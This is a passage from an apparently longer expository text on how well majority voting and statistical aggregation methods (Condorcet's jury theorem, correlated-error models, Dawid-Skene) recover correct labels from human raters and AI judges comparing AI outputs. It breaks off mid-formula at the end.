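If raters are drawn at random from a very large pool, their majority is right as often as if every rater had the pool's average competence. Suppose half the raters in the pool are right with probability 0.9 and the other half guess, so they are right with probability 0.5. A rater drawn at random is right with probability 0.7, and separate draws are independent, so Condorcet's original theorem applies with p = 0.7. The majority of three random raters is right 78.4% of the time. This is an average over all possible groups,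 including some with three guessers and some with three good raters.

When raters are drawn at random, a larger group is right more often than a smaller one, but a carefully chosen single rater can be right more often than either. If the developer in this example could identify the good half of the pool, one rater from it would be right 90% of the time, compared with about 87% for a majority of seven drawn at random.

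### More than two outputs

When raters choose among three or more outputs, often none receives more than half the votes. Majority rule extends naturally to plurality voting, in which the output with the most votes wins. List and Goodin prove a version of the theorem for this case. If each voter is more likely to choose the best option than any particular wrong one, the best option is more likely to win than any other, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. This condition can hold even when each voter's chance of choosing the best option is well below one half, because wrong votes may be spread over several options.

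The first part of the proof starts with any set of vote totals in which a wrong option wins, and swaps that option's total with the best option's. The best option wins under the swapped totals, which are always more probable than the originals because each voter is more likely to choose the best option than that wrong one. The second part uses the law of large numbers again. In a large enough group, each option's share of the vote settles near the probability that a voter chooses it, and that probability is highest for the best option.

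If each voter has a 0.4 probability of choosing the best of three options and a 0.3 probability of choosing each of the others, List and Goodin calculate that the best option wins outright 41.9% of the time with 11 voters, 66.6% with 51 and 72.6% with 71. With 11 voters, each wrong option wins 17.8% of the time. The other 22.5% of the time, there is a tie for first place, which they count as a failure.

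Ties matter even more in groups of the size that labelling projects use. With three raters and the same probabilities, the best output wins outright only 35.2% of the time, less than the 40% for one rater. In 21.6% of cases, each output gets one vote. If the developer breaks ties at random, the best output wins 42.4% of the time with three raters and 44.7% with five. The theorem's result holds for large groups, but here four extra raters add less than five percentage points.

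Asking for full rankings helps more. List and Goodin compare plurality voting with four rules that use each voter's complete ranking, including the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher a voter ranks it. With 11 voters and the same probabilities, these rules choose the best option outright between 50.5% and 53.9% of the time, compared with 41.9% for plurality. With 51 voters, they do so between 73.7% and 77.5% of the time, compared with 66.6%. The difference is considerable in the smaller group, which is closer in size to a labelling team, although List and Goodin stress how similar the rules are in large electorates. Some of the difference arises because plurality voting produces more ties.

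Their figures also depend on how they generate rankings. They fill each place in turn, choosing among the remaining options in proportion to their original probabilities. A voter then ranks the best option above a given wrong one with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57. This is the Bradley-Terry form, with the probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 in place of the exponentials of the scores. If raters compared these outputs two at a time, each comparison involving the best one would be a two-option vote among raters of competence about 0.57.

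When raters compare outputs in pairs, the majorities may contradict one another. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, voters prefer a to b by 8 to 5, b to c by 11 to 2, and c to a by 7 to 6, so no ranking agrees with all three results. If every voter judges every pair independently, with the same probability, above one half, of being right, the most probable true ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual judgements. Here that ranking is a, b, c, which overrules the narrow majority for c over a.

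### Three to five raters

Most of the pipelines described earlier used one rater per comparison, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* used three to five. With so few raters, the theorem implies only a modest gain, even if all its premises hold. Going from one rater to three raises the probability of a correct label by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is each rater's competence. This gain is at most 9.6 percentage points, when p is about 0.79. Going from one rater to five adds at most about 14.7 points.

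Majority voting reduces error less when raters find a comparison hard, which is where a developer may need it most. If each rater is right 80% of the time, five votes cut the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. If each is right 60% of the time, five votes cut it only from 40% to 31.7%, and getting the majority right 90% of the time takes about 40 raters.

The margin of the vote helps explain this. Shteingart and colleagues show that, if either output is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes, no other way of combining equally competent, independent votes makes fewer errors than majority rule. Their calculation also implies that the odds of the majority being right are

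[p/(1 − p)]ᵈ,

where d is the number of votes by which the majority leads. With three raters at 0.6, a 2–1 vote has d = 1, so its winner is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single rater's choice. A unanimous vote is right 77% of the time. But 72% of votes are 2–1, so on most items the two extra raters leave the developer with a label no more reliable than one rater would have given. Even among five raters, 57.6% of votes split 3–2.

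Stiennon and colleagues found that a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority vote of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. We can roughly compare this with the theorem if we treat the researchers as always right. If the theorem's premises also hold, the vote of three such raters should match the researchers' choice 81% of the time. The vote therefore gained about five points instead of the predicted nine.

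One possible reason is that the raters' errors were not independent. Another is that the researchers were sometimes wrong. Suppose the researchers picked the better summary 80% of the time, each rater did so 87% of the time, and all their errors were independent. A single rater would then match the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three would match them 77% of the time, even though the majority would be right 95% of the time. The two agreement rates alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

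## What happens when raters make the same mistakes?

Three raters who are each right on two-thirds of items can have a majority that is always right or one that is right only half the time, depending on how their errors overlap. If each rater errs on a different third of the items, the other two are right and outvote the error. If all three err on the same third, the majority is no more accurate than a single rater. In the worst case, exactly two raters err on half of the items, with each pair doing so equally often, and nobody errs on the other half. Each rater is then wrong on a third of the items, but the majority is wrong on half. Condorcet's theorem assumes independent errors, which would make the majority right 74% of the time.

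### Errors without contact

Raters' votes may not be independent in the theorem's sense, even if the raters work alone and cannot sway one another's labels. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give the example of a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, prevents them from talking to each other and adopts the majority view. The economists all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will get the answer wrong. One economist's mistake is therefore a sign that the figures are misleading, which makes it more likely that the others are mistaken too. A faulty theory that they all learned, or weather that gave them all a headache, would have the same effect.

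The argument rests on a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. If events that do not affect each other coincide more often than chance would predict, they have common causes, and the extra coincidence disappears once we hold those causes fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann list three kinds of common cause: voters' shared evidence, their shared ways of thinking, and surroundings such as noise or heat that are irrelevant to the question but affect how well people judge.

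Their examples come mostly from courts and politics, but similar cases arise in labelling projects. All raters on a project read the same instructions, and if these list thoroughness as a strength but don't mention padding, many raters may prefer the padded reply. Raters also see the same two outputs, so if one contains a fluent but false paragraph, every rater reads it. If hardly anyone in the pool knows the right dose of a medicine, extra raters mostly add people who don't know it either. Raters who ask the same AI assistant to check a claim are likely to get similar answers.

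Hiring can make shared mistakes more common. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and the InstructGPT paper both selected raters partly for agreement with the researchers. This removes careless raters, but also some who would have caught the researchers' own mistakes.

### Competent on average, or independent on one item

Raters may be right or wrong on the same items because one answer is often easier to recognise than the other. Suppose raters judge whether proofs are valid, half of the proofs are valid, and each rater is right on 90% of the valid proofs and 60% of the invalid ones. Each rater is then right 75% of the time overall. If we learn that one rater was right about a proof, that proof is more likely to be valid, so the chance that the next rater is right rises to 78%.

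Mathematicians usually deal with this by treating valid and invalid proofs separately. If the raters' votes have only the proof's validity in common, then within each group, whether one rater is right is independent of whether another is. Raters are right more than half the time in both groups, so the theorem applies to each.

But invalid proofs also differ from one another, since some contain an obvious slip and others have a flaw in a step that looks routine. To remove every link between the votes, we have to hold fixed everything that affects more than one rater, including the outputs, the instructions and any shared sources. Dietrich and Spiekermann call these fixed factors together the decision problem. For raters, this means one item judged under one set of conditions. Only personal factors can still vary, such as how tired or attentive each rater is, and these plausibly vary independently.

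However, we can no longer plausibly assume that every rater is more likely to be right than wrong. A typical rater may be wrong 70% of the time on the proof with the well-hidden flaw. An item like this is misleading, meaning that a typical rater is more likely to judge it incorrectly than correctly.

Dietrich and Spiekermann find this dilemma in Condorcet's premises, which require raters to be both independent and competent. Raters may well be competent on average over many items, but then they are not independent. They may be independent when we consider a single fixed item, but raters who are competent on average may not be competent on that item.

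| What we hold fixed | Are raters independent? | Is a rater more often right than wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Implausible | Plausible |
| Which answer is correct | Implausible | Plausible |
| The item and everything raters share | Plausible | Implausible for every item |

Both premises can hold when raters judge no misleading items, and a developer who knew this was the case could rely on the original theorem. But Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that real sets of questions almost always include some on which the raters' shared evidence is misleading.

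The philosopher David Estlund has challenged even the middle row of the table. His objection, known as the disjunction problem, concerns votes in which one option is much more specific than the other. For example, voters might choose between one exact design for a road bridge and any other bridge. The exact design seems unlikely to be best, so voters may reject it even when it is. Dietrich and Spiekermann compare this to the claim that someone's breakfast contained exactly 139 corn flakes, which sounds improbable even when it is true. They reply that the problem arises only when one option is far more specific than the other, and that voters can still be right most of the time overall, since the vaguer option is usually correct.

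The objection is weak when raters choose between two complete outputs, because both are equally specific. It matters more when raters judge whether a long answer is entirely free of errors. If 5% of answers are flawless, a rater who always reports an error is right 95% of the time but wrong about every flawless answer. The same is true of a majority of such raters. Dietrich and Spiekermann's reply defends the majority's overall accuracy, but that accuracy is of little use to a developer who is looking for the flawless answers.

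### A theorem for fallible majorities

Dietrich and Spiekermann's repaired theorem still assumes that raters judge each fixed item independently, but it weakens the competence assumption. Raters may be worse than chance on some items, as long as items on which their competence is 1/2 + e are at least as common as items on which it is 1/2 − e, for every e above zero. For example, items with competence 0.7 must be at least as common as items with 0.3, and items with 0.51 at least as common as items with 0.49. The theorem also assumes that all raters have the same competence on any given item.

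The theorem has two conclusions. As an odd-sized group grows, its majority is right at least as often as before, counted over all items. In the limit, the majority is right on a share of items equal to

(share with competence above 1/2) + ½ × (share with competence exactly 1/2).

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives the same limit. If competence is never exactly one half on any item, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of items on which competence is below one half as the number of raters grows.

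Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of being right on 80% of items and a 30% chance on the other 20%, which are misleading. One rater is then right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. The table shows how often the majority is right as the group grows, both for these raters and for raters who are right 62% of the time on every item and err independently.

| Raters | Majority right on ordinary items | Majority right on misleading items | Majority right overall | If competence were 0.62 on every item |
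|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | 80.0% | About 99% |

Majority-vote accuracy never exceeds 80%, however many raters vote. Adding raters improves the labels on ordinary items but worsens them on misleading ones, and overall accuracy rises only because ordinary items are more common. With three raters, accuracy is less than one percentage point below what it would be if their errors were independent. A developer who tested three-rater votes would therefore see almost no sign of a problem, even though majority voting can't correct the labels on the fifth of items that are misleading.

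The example also shows why the theorem holds. Going from one rater to three adds 8.4 points on ordinary items, where competence is 0.7, and subtracts 8.4 points on misleading ones, where it is 0.3. The net gain is therefore (0.8 − 0.2) × 8.4, or about 5 points. If every level of competence above one half is at least as common as the level equally far below it, the gains are at least as large as the losses.

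Without that condition, a larger group can do worse even when raters are good on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of raters who are right 99% of the time on half of the problems and 49% of the time on the other half. One rater is right 74% of the time. Three raters do very slightly better, but a majority of 101 is right only 71% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 63%, and accuracy falls towards 50% as the group grows. Voting adds little on the easy problems because one rater already gets almost all of them right. On the hard problems, adding raters raises the chance of a wrong answer from 51% towards 100%. The decline would be hard to notice in groups of the size that labelling projects use.

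A developer can meet the requirement that all raters be equally competent on an item by drawing them at random from a large pool. Each rater's chance of being right on an item is then the share of the pool that would pick the better output. A misleading item is one on which most of the pool would pick the worse output. A very large vote finds the pool's majority choice on each item, so its accuracy is the share of items on which that choice is the better output.

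Shared errors also weaken the evidence from a unanimous vote. If five independent raters with competence 0.62 all agree, they are right 92% of the time. In the 80/20 example, five raters who agree are right only 79% of the time, because raters are as likely to agree on the worse output of a misleading item as on the better output of an ordinary one.

More raters cannot make up for evidence that none of them has. As Dietrich and Spiekermann loosely put it, in the limit a group performs "as good as the facts". Someone checking a proof has all the relevant evidence and may still miss the flaw, but someone comparing two summaries of a medical scan without seeing the scan may have no way to tell which is accurate. Dietrich and Spiekermann suggest that perhaps a crowd can become infallible only if every new member brings new private evidence. Raters who each ran a program on inputs they chose themselves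 would come closer to this than raters who all read the same code.

The repaired theorem also changes the case for letting raters talk. Dietrich and Spiekermann count whatever raters share in discussion as part of the problem they face, so discussion doesn't threaten independence on a fixed item, as it does under Condorcet's premises. Its value depends on whether it makes raters more competent on that item. If one rater tells the others the correct dose of a medicine, a misleading item may become an ordinary one. In the example, turning half of the misleading items into ordinary ones would raise the limit from 80% to 90%. A persuasive rater with the wrong dose would have the opposite effect.

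### How many independent raters is a group worth?

Statisticians often summarise this kind of dependence by asking how many independent raters would give equally steady results. Record each rater's judgement of an item as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the correlation between two raters' records across items. It is 0 if the raters err independently and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. If every pair has the same c and every rater the same average competence p, the share of right votes among n raters has variance

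[p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)c].

The first factor is the variance for n independent raters. Correlation inflates it by the second factor, so the group's vote share varies as much as that of

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent raters. This is the effective number of raters. As n grows, it approaches 1/c and never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, Aksu notes, even a thousand voters are worth only about ten.

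In the 80/20 example, the correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two kinds of items. The correlation equals the variance of competence across items divided by p(1 − p), which is 0.0256/0.2356, or about 0.11. Three raters are worth about 2.5 independent ones, five are worth about 3.5, and eleven are worth about 5.3. No group, however large, is worth more than about nine.

The effective number measures how much the vote share fluctuates and can be a misleading guide to accuracy. Suppose competence is 0.9 on half of the items and 0.6 on the rest. The correlation is 0.12, slightly higher than in the 80/20 example, and the effective number cannot exceed 8.3. Yet the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, because competence is above one half on every item. Aksu draws the same distinction between shared causes that only slow the majority's improvement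 as raters are added and shared causes that push the whole group below chance. Only the second kind prevents the error rate from falling to zero, and we cannot tell from the correlation alone which kind is present.

Theorists have studied correlated votes since the 1980s, and *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) surveys their work. In 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that as a group grows, its majority still becomes almost certain to be right if the average covariance between voters (an unscaled measure of correlation) is small enough. He also considered interchangeable voters, for whom the probability of a pattern of votes depends only on how many votes are right, not on who cast them. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such voters behave like independent voters who share a level of competence drawn at random. The 80/20 example has this form, with the draw deciding whether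 an item is ordinary or misleading.

Ladha and another theorist, Berg, also modelled opinions that spread from voter to voter. In one of their models, each rater in turn draws a ball from an urn, votes as it is marked, and puts it back with another of the same kind. If the urn starts with two balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong", each rater is right two-thirds of the time. Three raters have a correct majority 70% of the time, and the figure approaches 75% as the group grows, so a large group is more accurate than one rater but still often wrong. This kind of influence could affect paid raters who see earlier labels or discuss their work, but not raters who work in isolation.

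Pivato proves that a suitable voting rule still finds the right answer in very large groups of correlated voters if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Suppose 1,000 raters work in 100 teams of ten, and everyone in a team always votes alike. Their votes are as informative as those of 100 independent raters, and adding more teams keeps improving the result. If the same raters form ten teams of 100, their votes are only as informative as those of ten independent raters, and making the teams bigger doesn't help.

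Pivato's theorem covers voters who influence one another through a social network, provided the network is not too densely connected, and voters who deliberate, provided nobody is too influential. Raters who copy a colleague or two could meet these conditions. But all raters see the same instructions and outputs, and the covariance these create stays the same however many raters the developer adds. The theorem does not cover this source of shared error, which may well be the more important one for paid raters.

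### Following one source

Philip Boland and colleagues studied dependence on a single opinion leader in 1989. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the model. Voters start out independent, each with competence p above one half. Each then either adopts the leader's opinion, with probability f, or keeps their own. A very large majority still approaches certainty if f is below

1 − 1/(2p).

The formula comes from the case where the leader is wrong. A voter is then right only by ignoring the leader and judging correctly, which has probability (1 − f)p. The majority can overrule the leader's mistake only if this probability exceeds one half. That requires f to be below about 29% for voters with competence 0.7 and below about 44% for voters with competence 0.9. Even voters who never err on their own must follow the leader less than half the time.

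Paid raters rarely have a leader among them, but a shared AI assistant can have the same effect. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, raters are right 70% of the time on their own, and each follows the assistant with probability 0.6. One rater is then right 82% of the time instead of 70%, and a majority of three is right 88% of the time instead of 78%. But a majority of eleven is right 90.5% of the time with the assistant and 92.2% without it. A majority of 101 independent raters would almost never err, while a majority of 101 raters with the assistant is right only about 90% of the time, because when raters follow the assistant this often, the majority of a large group almost always matches the assistant's answer.

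For a developer who collects three labels per item, the assistant in this example is a clear improvement. Pivato notes that Estlund likewise found conditions under which opinion leaders make a majority more reliable. However, the example favours the raters by assuming that they ignore the assistant as often when it is wrong as when it is right, and that their own judgement is no worse on the items it gets wrong. If raters and the assistant fail on the same obscure facts, and raters defer most when they know least, the vote will correct fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

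### Votes with other votes in mind

The theorems so far assume that each voter reports an honest judgement. In 1996 David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed that voters may have reason not to, even if all they want is the correct result. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a jury of eleven. One juror's private information suggests guilt, but she reasons that her vote matters only if the other ten split five to five. Their combined information would then favour guilt by only six to five, which she thinks is too little to convict, so she votes to acquit. If all eleven have information suggesting guilt and reason this way, they unanimously acquit the defendant.

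Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this reasoning depends on jurors having an extreme motive, which is to care only about the result. A juror who cares even a little about voting truthfully will usually do so, because her chance of deciding the result is small. Pivato adds McLennan's result that, if all voters want the group to be right, no voter gains by departing from the combination of strategies that gives the group its best chance of being right. Strategic voters can therefore do at least as well as honest ones if they settle on that combination.

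The argument about juries has little bearing on raters. They don't reason like the juror because they usually have no stake in the final label and may not even know that others are judging the same item. Dietrich and Spiekermann's reply does not fully carry over to raters either, because each vote in a small panel has a large chance of being decisive. If three raters are each right 70% of the time, the other two split 42% of the time.

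Payment can give raters a different reason to think about one another's votes. Suppose a rater believes output A is probably better but expects 80% of the other raters to choose B, which sounds more confident. If the developer pays a bonus for matching another rater's label, the rater expects to earn it 80% of the time by choosing B and only 20% by choosing A. Raters who want the bonus will produce high agreement on B, even if many of them privately prefer A. McLennan's result applies to voters who want the group to be right, so it does not cover raters who are trying to match each other. A bonus for matching expert-checked labels would not create this incentive, as long as raters cannot tell which items were checked.

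### Measured correlation

The most direct measurements of shared error come from AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven developers, including the models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most test items came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each item. In two of its three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, a judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally between low, medium and high human disagreement, and treated the majority's label as correct.

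A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, which resemble preference data more closely. Each item has two outputs, and the correct choice does not depend on a vote. For all four tests, Kohli recorded which judges got each item wrong, averaged the correlations between pairs of judges, and calculated the effective number of votes with the formula above. For MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges gave 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes.

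| Dataset | Effective votes from nine judges | Majority right | Best single judge right | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The predictions come from simulations in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors but voted independently. On three of the four datasets, the nine judges together did worse than the best single judge, although a developer would need correct labels to identify that judge. On MNLI, all nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they voted independently. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 0.02%.

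Using models from different developers helped very little. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from two developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. Removing one judge improved the majority's accuracy in six cases out of nine.

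Some of the shared errors on ChaosNLI may not be errors. The correct label there is a human consensus, and the judges often saw a contradiction where most people did not. Only 16.5% of the correct labels on MNLI were "contradiction", but wrongly answering "contradiction" made up 51% of the confusions on items that every judge got wrong. The models may have read the sentences more strictly than people do, perhaps because they understood the question differently. This doubt mostly doesn't apply to RewardBench, where the correct answers do not come from a vote, and the effective number was lowest there.

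Kohli also tried to separate shared error from the effect of some items being harder. In the simulations, Kohli let each judge's error rate vary with how much people had disagreed about an item, and on MNLI this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the predicted and actual majority. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what is hard for a language model. An item that people find easy may mislead every model, and Kohli's method counts that as correlation beyond difficulty, though under the repaired theorem it is just a misleading item. All nine models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not hold for newer judges.

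Kohli reports effective numbers for people too, between 4.0 and 5.8 for ten human labels per item, and concludes that the problem seems specific to AI judges. The comparison favours people, because the ten labels came from the same distribution that determined the correct answer. If 70 of the 100 people made the same mistake, their answer counted as correct and the other 30 people's as wrong. On a task with two options, a typical person's competence therefore can't fall below one half. Kohli measured how often most AI judges are wrong together, but the human figures only show how much people's agreement varies from item to item.

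Neither Kohli nor the writers on jury theorems give a comparable figure for paid raters who compare AI outputs. The figures that Stiennon and colleagues published for summaries allow a rough estimate. Their raters matched the researchers' choice about 72% of the time and matched one another about 72% of the time. If the researchers were always right, each rater had competence 0.72, and two independent raters would disagree on 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 40% of comparisons. They actually disagreed on 28%. Correlation reduces disagreement in proportion, so

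c = 1 − 0.28/0.40 ≈ 0.31.

At that correlation, three raters are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more raters can never raise the equivalent above 3.3. That would put these raters not far from Kohli's AI judges, although the tasks differ and the two agreement rates may not come from exactly the same comparisons.

The estimate depends heavily on trusting the researchers' judgments. If researchers and raters both picked the better summary 83% of the time and erred independently, the agreement rates would be almost the same as those observed. The data therefore fit a correlation of either about 0.31 or zero. To distinguish between these, a developer needs correct answers from a source other than people's impressions of the same outputs, such as a program's test results or facts someone has looked up.

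## Can quality be recovered from the ratings alone?

When two raters compare the same outputs and usually agree, each seems to confirm the other. Suppose both have competence p and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Two raters who each independently pick the better of two outputs with probability 0.84 will agree 73% of the time, about the rate that Ouyang and colleagues found among their screened raters. If that probability is 0.16, they will also agree 73% of the time. Any probability p gives the same agreement rate as 1 − p, so the rate alone can't show whether raters usually pick the better output or the worse one.

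Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, does not help. Its formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When raters see two outputs in random order, chance agreement is one half. If the raters are independent and each picks the better output with probability p, κ is (2p − 1)². κ is therefore the same for good raters with competence p and bad raters with competence 1 − p. For example, competences of 0.84 and 0.16 both give a κ of 0.46.

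Few developers would believe that their raters are right only 16% of the time. Shared errors are harder to dismiss. If the correlation between two raters' errors is c, they agree with probability

1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − c).

Agreement of 73% between raters is consistent with each rater picking the better response 84% of the time with no correlation between their errors, 70% of the time with a correlation of 0.36, or 50% of the time with a correlation of 0.46. In the last case, the raters do no better than chance but still tend to choose the same response.

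Larger panels don't remove the problem. In the earlier example with misleading items, about 70% of votes go to the better output on an ordinary item, and about 70% go to the worse output on a misleading one. A developer who sees only the votes sees splits of about 70 to 30 throughout, just as if every rater had competence 0.7 on every item. So no calculation on the votes can show whether the majority of a very large panel is wrong on a fifth of items or on almost none. Any method that improves on a simple majority has to add an assumption or use information besides the votes.

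### Votes of unequal weight

Suppose a developer already knows how competent each rater is. Dietrich and Spiekermann cite work by Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and Shapley and Grofman (1984), among others, on which voting rule is then most likely to be right. For independent raters it is a weighted majority, in which a rater of competence p has the weight

log[p/(1 − p)].

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If the two outputs are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, a vote for output A from a rater of competence p multiplies the odds in A's favour by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum of weighted votes, and A wins if the sum is positive. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts towards B. Equally competent raters get equal weights,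 which gives a simple majority vote.

In the earlier group, the raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and a simple majority is right only 79% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weaker raters can never outvote the first. The weighted vote therefore ignores them and is right 90% of the time. In a group with one rater who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 70% of the time, the weighted vote is more accurate than the best rater. Each of the four has a weight of 0.85, so they overrule the first rater only when all four disagree with that rater. The weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the best rater and 89.0% for a simple majority.

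The rule requires independent raters as well as known competences. Suppose one rater has competence 0.9 and two others copy the same AI assistant, which is right 80% of the time. The copiers have weights of 1.39 each, or 2.77 together, which is more than the first rater's 2.20. Although the developer has all three competences correct, the assistant's opinion is counted twice, so the weighted vote always follows the assistant and is right only 80% of the time.

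### Estimating competence from agreement

Developers rarely know their raters' competence, but with three or more raters they can sometimes infer it. If two raters with competences p₁ and p₂ err independently and chance agreement is one half, their kappa is (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Three raters form three pairs, which gives three equations for the three unknown competences.

Suppose the first rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. The kappas are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so

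(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64,

and the first rater's competence is 0.9 or 0.1. The others then have 0.6 each, or 0.4 each. Assuming that raters beat chance on average rules out the second set of answers. The three raters from the weighting example would produce these agreement rates, so the developer could find their weights without a single correct answer.

Dawid and Skene published the standard method of this kind in 1979. It gives each rater a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, which states how likely the rater is to give each label when the true answer is A and when it is B. The table can therefore capture a habit such as favouring whichever output comes first. The method starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority labels, and fills in each rater's table by comparing their labels with the guesses. It then uses the tables to update the guesses.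 For each item,

probability that t is the true answer ∝ (how common answer t is) × (product, over raters, of the chance that each would give the label they gave if t were true).

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. In the example, the first rater matches the majority 82% of the time and the other two 76% of the time, so those are the first estimates of their accuracy. Further rounds move the estimates slowly towards 90%, 60% and 60%. With those values, if the first rater says A and the others say B, the odds for A are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4 to 1, so the method favours A even though the majority chose B. When it next updates the tables, each vote for B on this item counts as 0.8 of an error and 0.2 of a correct answer.

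A lone rater can win in this way only because of how often they agreed with the others elsewhere, and shared errors distort that record. One example is the rater with competence 0.9 and the two who copy an assistant. The copiers agree with each other every time and with the first rater 74% of the time. From these rates, the three equations give the copiers a competence of 1 and the first rater 0.74, which ranks the most accurate of the three last.

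The method also assumes that a rater's error rates are the same on every item with the same true answer, so it can't account for misleading items. It also needs several raters to judge the same items, because one label per comparison, as in most of the early pipelines, gives it no agreement to learn from. Even *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which collected several labels per item, had so many raters that each judged only about 19 to 31 items on average. If a rater has judged 25 items, an estimate of their competence has a standard error of about 0.09, even when the developer knows every answer. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a rater with a competence of 0.6 from one with 0.7.

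### Tests with known answers

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima compared Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting on four sets of labels from online workers (*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, 2023). They drew random subsets with two, five or eight labels per item and checked the results against correct answers. Workers judged whether one text follows from another ("entailment" in the table), which of two events came first ("event order"), which meaning a word has ("word sense"), or whether a text is positive or negative ("sentiment").

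| Task | Majority, 2 labels | Dawid-Skene, 2 labels | Majority, 5 labels | Dawid-Skene, 5 labels | Majority, 8 labels | Dawid-Skene, 8 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 76.9% | 75.7% | 84.5% | 89.9% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| Event order | 78.9% | 84.2% | 89.4% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| Word sense | 97.3% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Sentiment | 88.2% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 94.4% |

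With five labels, the method gained 5.4 percentage points on entailment and 3.5 on event order, and almost nothing on the other two tasks. The two tasks with large gains also had workers who labelled many items and were right about half the time. Ueda and colleagues believe these workers were spammers. The method handles such guessers well because their errors are independent of everyone else's and their low agreement with other workers makes them easy to identify. The gains are therefore good evidence that the method can find careless raters, but little evidence that it can correct errors that careful raters share.

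The researchers also tried giving less weight to workers who answer many items. With two labels per item, this raised the majority's accuracy on entailment from 76.9% to as much as 80.9%, but it slightly lowered accuracy on sentiment. The weighting helps when the busiest workers are less accurate than the rest, but the researchers acknowledge that a developer usually can't check this without correct answers. The question matters for preference data because about 20 people produced some 80% of Anthropic's early comparisons.

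A later method, GLAD, also allows for items that differ in difficulty. If a rater has ability α and an item has easiness β, the rater is right with probability

σ(αβ),

where σ is again the logistic function. Ability can be negative, but easiness is always positive. A very hard item therefore pulls a good rater's chance of being right down towards one half and never below it. If nine in ten raters prefer a reply with a dead link, GLAD has no way to represent the item as one that misleads them, and will probably treat it as easy. In Ueda and colleagues' tests, its accuracy was mostly within one percentage point of Dawid and Skene's method.

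Simulations can hide this weakness. *OpinionRank* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) weights raters by how often they agree with one another, treating each agreement as a recommendation and ranking raters much as Google's PageRank ranks web pages by their links. In one experiment, Dawson and Polikar generated labels from GLAD's formula, and both OpinionRank and GLAD passed 99% accuracy as the number of raters grew. They point out that the jury theorem predicts this, since the simulated raters were better than chance on average. The simulation included some raters who were usually wrong, but it had no items that misled the good raters.

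Other methods also estimate how workers' errors are correlated. One of these, Enhanced BCC, does well on many datasets, according to Ueda and colleagues. Such a method could in principle give less weight to two raters who copy the same assistant, if enough others work without it, but it cannot detect a mistake that is typical of the whole pool.

### A version for preference data

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's method to comparisons of AI outputs. Raters can prefer either output or call a tie, so each rater's table has three rows and three columns. The method infers the most probable true preference for each comparison and drops the comparisons it classes as ties.

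It then gives the remaining comparisons different weights in training. Each rater gets a reliability score, the average chance that they give the correct label, and the researchers use these scores to measure how firmly the reliable raters agree. The measure runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Three equally reliable raters who split 2–1 score only 0.08. But the final formula turns a score s into the weight

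½ [tanh(s/λ) + 1],

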